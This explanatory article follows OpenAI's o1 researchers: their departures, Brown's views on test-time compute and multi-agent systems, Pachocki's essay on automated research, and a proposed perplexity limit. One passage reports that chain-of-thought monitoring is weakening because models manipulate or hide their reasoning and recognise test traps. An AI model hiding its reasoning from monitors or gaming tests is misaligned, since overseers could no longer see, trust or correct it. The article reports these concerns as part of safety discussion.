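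Meta hired the largest group. In the summer of 2025, Shengjia Zhao, Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung joined its new Superintelligence Labs, and Zhao became the lab's chief scientist. The five made up almost a quarter of the people credited as foundational contributors to o1.

Fedus, one of the seven research leaders, founded the startup Periodic Labs. BestHub's summary of an article about the Musk trial lists Periodic Labs among several companies with multibillion-dollar valuations that former OpenAI leaders started. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* named Max Schwarzer, another foundational contributor, among the year's prominent departures.

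| Person | Credit for o1 | Later move, or post on the date given |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | Research leadership | OpenAI's chief scientist, September 2026 |
| Szymon Sidor | Research leadership | OpenAI researcher, August 2025 |
| Jerry Tworek | Research leadership (overall) | Left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation |
| Liam Fedus | Research leadership | Left and founded Periodic Labs |
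| Ilya Sutskever | Foundational contributor | Left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Noam Brown | Foundational contributor | OpenAI researcher, 2025 |
| Zhao, Bansal, Ren, Wei and Chung | Foundational contributors | Left for Meta in summer 2025 |
| Max Schwarzer | Foundational contributor | Left by July 2026 |

At least two of the seven research leaders and seven of the 21 foundational contributors have left OpenAI at some point, for a total of at least nine of the 28.

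Some executives listed on the o1 page have also left OpenAI. Murati now runs her own company, Thinking Machines Lab. Barret Zoph, whom OpenAI credited with organisational leadership, left, returned to run enterprise sales and had left again by July 2026.

### Tworek's resignation and Core Automation

Tworek, whom OpenAI had named as o1's overall research leader, has left the company. *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026) reported on 7 January that he had resigned in a post on X after nearly seven years, by then a vice president of research. He said that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" and that the decision had been emotionally difficult.

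Anonymous sources gave reporters a more specific explanation. Wired reported that Tworek left after OpenAI sided with Pachocki in a dispute over research direction, according to the headline and summary in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. The Financial Times published a longer account in early February. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), that account drew on ten current and former employees and described OpenAI moving staff and computing power from long-term research to ChatGPT.

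According to The American Bazaar's summary of that report, OpenAI repeatedly turned down Tworek's requests for more resources, and the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps absorbing new information without forgetting what it already knows. Today's models mostly learn during training and then stay fixed. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a former senior employee said OpenAI had been willing in theory to support other kinds of research, but that anyone doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

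Tworek's public statement is consistent with these reports, although the part the press quoted doesn't mention Pachocki. The reports may still be one-sided, since people who have left a company or lost an argument inside it have more reason to talk to journalists about it. Scott had already described the same competition for processors between research and products in 2023. Tworek had directed o1, but if Wired's sources are right, Pachocki had more say over what OpenAI would work on next.

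Tworek, who ran o1, soon started a company to do the research he had in mind. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reported that he wanted to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting by automating its own research. Small teams would direct AI agents to do work that once required whole organisations. Core Automation also said it was developing network designs that scale better than the Transformer and learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, the methods behind o1. The Decoder also relayed a report by The Information that one of his aims is a model that needs a hundredth of the usual training data.

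The Information reported that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. The first round was $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel reportedly among the investors, according to the research firm Sacra's *Core Automation*. By May 2026, Core Automation was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million at about four times that valuation. Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing in August in which the company sought up to $500 million, and reported that Tworek had by then recruited from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

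## What they say about test-time compute, AGI timelines and the pace of development

Tworek left OpenAI to look for new methods, while Brown, who stayed, argues that people have barely explored what existing methods can do with more time and money.

### Thinking for longer and in parallel

Brown starts from the pattern in o1's launch plots: models do better on almost any reasoning test the longer they think. They use the time to work through cases, rule out possibilities and build on what they have found. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) that the obstacle is waiting time, because nobody wants to "sit around for three years waiting for a response".

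His solution is to run many agents at once, much as a founder hires a team. An agent here is a copy of the model that can use tools and work through a task by itself. This still uses test-time compute, but in parallel, which is less efficient than one long chain of thought because no single agent has all the context.

OpenAI measured the loss in efficiency when it released GPT-5.6. On some tests, four agents finished in half the time of one, at twice the cost. Sixteen agents followed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient, according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese article with a transcript of the interview. Brown said that the results depend heavily on the task. Web research is easy to divide up and mathematics fairly easy, but he doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than one.

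Most multi-agent systems have a coordinator that hands out tasks and collects the results, and the agents under it usually can't talk to each other. Brown's team imposes much less structure. Any agent can send a message straight into another's context, and the agents work out for themselves how to use this. According to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026), Brown said that hierarchies emerged. These were not entirely spontaneous, since OpenAI gives the agents some guidance on communicating and the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people organise themselves.

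### The Navier–Stokes run

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows. The fluid's speed can then grow without limit in a finite time.

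OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents solved the problem in 88 hours, producing 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each agent therefore averaged 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. One agent writing at that speed would need 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, to produce as much text. Patel estimated that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years.

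These are rough averages, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. A lone agent might have needed less than 100 years to find the proof, since it could have seen all its own work and would not have duplicated the work of other agents. If the result for four agents held at every scale, speed would grow with the square root of the number of agents. Then 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have taken 8,800 hours, or about a year. But that extrapolates from a measurement on 16 agents to 10,000. Brown said OpenAI had not tried the problem with one agent and did not have good evidence about scaling this far.

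OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

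Brown would not give the multi-agent system even 10% of the credit. He said the success came mainly from a very strong general model, and that multi-agent systems get too much attention because they are new and eye-catching. He works on those systems himself, so he has no obvious motive to play them down. But without a single-agent comparison, the 10% is only his judgement. The model may well have been able to find the proof alone, but probably not in four days, so the system's share of the credit also depends on whether speed counts.

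OpenAI's staff also helped by setting separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove the conjecture, and by having another AI tool pass the best ideas between the groups. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours.

The effort began after OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that information about their method had reached OpenAI. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

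### Judging models by cost

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (June 2026), Brown argued that a single test score is incomplete if a model's ability depends on how much thinking it does. GPT-5.5 disappointed people at first because it scored only a few points above GPT-5.4 on some tests, but GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer. With equal thinking time, the gap was large. A developer can also raise a score easily by running a model five times and keeping the best answer. Brown wants developers either to set a budget for each test or to plot results against tokens, cost or time, as OpenAI did for o1.

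People often suggest letting each model think until its score stops rising. Brown says this worked for GPT-3, which gained little from extra time. Today's models can keep improving for weeks, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found them still improving at 100 million tokens. OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so nobody finds out what the old one could have done with more time.

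Brown gave the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. An internal OpenAI model disproved it on what he called a "dirt cheap" budget. Other people then obtained the disproof from the already public GPT-5.5 by asking it for possible strategies and telling it to pursue the promising ones. Brown guessed that an automated version of this process would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The example slightly overstates GPT-5.5's ability, because the people steering it already knew that the conjecture was false.

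The same argument applies to tests for dangerous abilities. AI companies run these before releasing a model, but Brown says their policies mostly don't specify how much to spend on them. A model that can't help with a weapon on a budget of $10 might be able to on $10 million. He suggested measuring how much a model improves up to an affordable budget and projecting its performance at larger ones, though he said there was little research on how well this works.

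More thinking time doesn't help with every task. If a model hasn't learned when Abraham Lincoln was born, a week of thinking won't produce the date. Brown also found that GPT-5.5 could make the poker algorithms from his doctorate about 1,000 times faster but couldn't invent a better one, no matter how much time it had.

### Brown's forecasts

Brown has several times underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2017 he said with more than 90% confidence that AI would not write a thought-provoking novel within ten years, and that he would be very afraid of AGI if it did. He offers the novel as one sign of intelligence, not a full definition of AGI. By May 2026 he was saying in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that the prediction was "not looking great". He thought existing models could probably already write such a novel with enough supporting software.

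Brown's trend for mathematics was more precise. He measures problems by how long they take a human mathematician, and finds that the length models can handle has grown about tenfold a year. GSM8K's school problems take about 5 seconds, MATH problems 1 minute, AIME problems 10 minutes, and International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the step for 2025, 100 minutes. At that rate, models would handle problems that take 1,000 minutes (17 hours) in 2026, about four weeks of full-time work in 2027, and about ten months in 2028. Brown expected models to solve a Millennium problem around 2028.

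Two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result, Brown was betting against a researcher at a leading AI company who thought it would take until after 2027. Brown expected it earlier than that, but it came even sooner than he expected. One researcher who worked on the problem reportedly used to feel confident predicting AI progress a year ahead and now looks only three months ahead.

The result shows that mathematics progressed faster than someone with access to OpenAI's internal models had forecast, but not that AI can now do any task that would take a mathematician years. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and some others, and reported solving only this one and the Euler problem. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, and the agents produced a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

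The earlier points in Brown's series also used far fewer than 130 billion tokens. He presented the trend without giving a budget, and he criticizes benchmarks for the same omission. Spending millions of dollars on one problem may have shown early what cheaper models will do later.

Brown does not expect the same speed in AI research. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, he told Patel, but machine learning also depends on experiments. Researchers need enough processors to train a model, and they have to see the result before they can choose the next experiment. For example, if a project took 70 days of thinking and 30 days of waiting for experiments, and AI made the thinking 100 times faster, the project would still take 30.7 days, so it would go only about three times as fast.

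For this reason he thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI) will speed up research gradually, without making it 100 times faster overnight. He said that a threefold speed-up would already be enormous, and he did not rule out 50% or tenfold. Patel asked how much progress OpenAI would lose if it had a hundredth of its computing power but employed the smartest people in the world. Brown said it would lose a lot, but not 99%. His answer implies that better thinking can make up for some missing experiments. He also pointed out that AI can speed up AI research if it is good at building better learning systems, even if it isn't good at everything.

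His predicted dates for AGI have changed more than his reasoning. In June 2025 he told Latent Space that waiting for slow models to finish was "the strongest case for long timelines", and gave drug trials as an extreme example.

Outsiders disagree with him in both directions. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that swarms of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030.

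### Pachocki on automated research and slowing down

Pachocki has given target dates for an automated AI researcher, but not for AGI. In an OpenAI livestream in October 2025, he and Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that reasoning models could already carry out research projects. He listed building an automated researcher as the first of OpenAI's three priorities, but did not say whether the company had met the intern goal.

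Pachocki begins the essay's argument with computing power, which he thinks drives progress over any period of several years. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that the present pace could continue into RSI, with jumps over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023. He argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

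The difficulty is knowing how such systems will behave in situations unlike their training. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't have one soon without the help of stronger AI. They therefore have to check by observation, and OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on the rule against supervising the chain of thought. Pachocki says OpenAI's tests show that it is becoming less reliable, and gives three causes:

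- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, some of which OpenAI has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write out no reasoning at all.

Brown also told Patel that whenever developers change a model because of something they saw in its chain of thought, they push it slightly towards hiding such thoughts. Models also learn about this kind of monitoring from their pretraining data. Testing is getting harder too. Brown said that models given a mathematics problem and a file of answers sometimes leave the file alone because they recognise a trap. Both men see a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as an alignment failure, and Brown said it showed that people had underestimated AI.

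Pachocki thinks the weakening may be reversible. One idea is to train monitors that read the network's internal activity as well as its words. But he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

He thinks the best argument for continuing at speed is that defenders will need powerful AI of their own, because other people's AI will be able to break into computer systems and perhaps help create pathogens. He accepts this argument but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness. In his view, no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

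This is in tension with Pachocki's statement that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the only way to stay at the frontier. He says this doesn't make a rapid speed-up the right choice for the field as a whole. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he doesn't say what would trigger this.

### The perplexity proposal

In late November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a more concrete way to slow down. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The yardstick they suggested came from Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

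perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every one a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gave them 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

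The o-series supports Kaplan's first objection. Most of what separated o1 from GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and perplexity, which measures text prediction, could miss much of that. But perplexity does track pretraining, which Pachocki says is making models more capable without any written reasoning for people to read. Given his worries about monitoring, a limit on perplexity could help by slowing the gains that are hardest to monitor, but it would need to be combined with a limit on reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

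### Tworek's disagreement, and the quieter colleagues

In January 2026, Tworek told Core Memory that high-risk, pioneering work had become hard to do at OpenAI as it grew more conservative. He thinks the other large AI companies have become conservative too, and that there may be bigger and better ideas elsewhere. His criticism is about which research gets done, and it doesn't show that current methods will stop working. He is now pursuing the alternatives he proposes, such as continuous learning, at Core Automation.

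In his essay, Pachocki takes the opposite view, that real progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. If he is right, a startup is a poor place to look for the next breakthrough. RLSlow fits his view, since it came out of a company with a great deal of computing power. But Brown told Latent Space that a colleague left OpenAI before o1 came out, thinking the Strawberry models weren't such a big deal, and that the colleague's new employer, a competitor, changed its whole research agenda once it saw o1. Tworek worries that even people close to a good idea can undervalue it, as this colleague did.

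Brown also favors pretraining more than Tworek does. In May 2026 he said that AI might in theory learn everything from scratch by reinforcement learning one day, but that he didn't think this was the right path for the foreseeable future. He said researchers had pursued the idea from about 2017 to 2021, and pretraining on internet text had worked better.

Kaiser, Sidor and Lightman have made few dated forecasts. Lightman joined Brown and Akkaya for the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital. According to Sequoia's summary, the team saw o1 as an important step towards AGI but thought the path from there was unclear.
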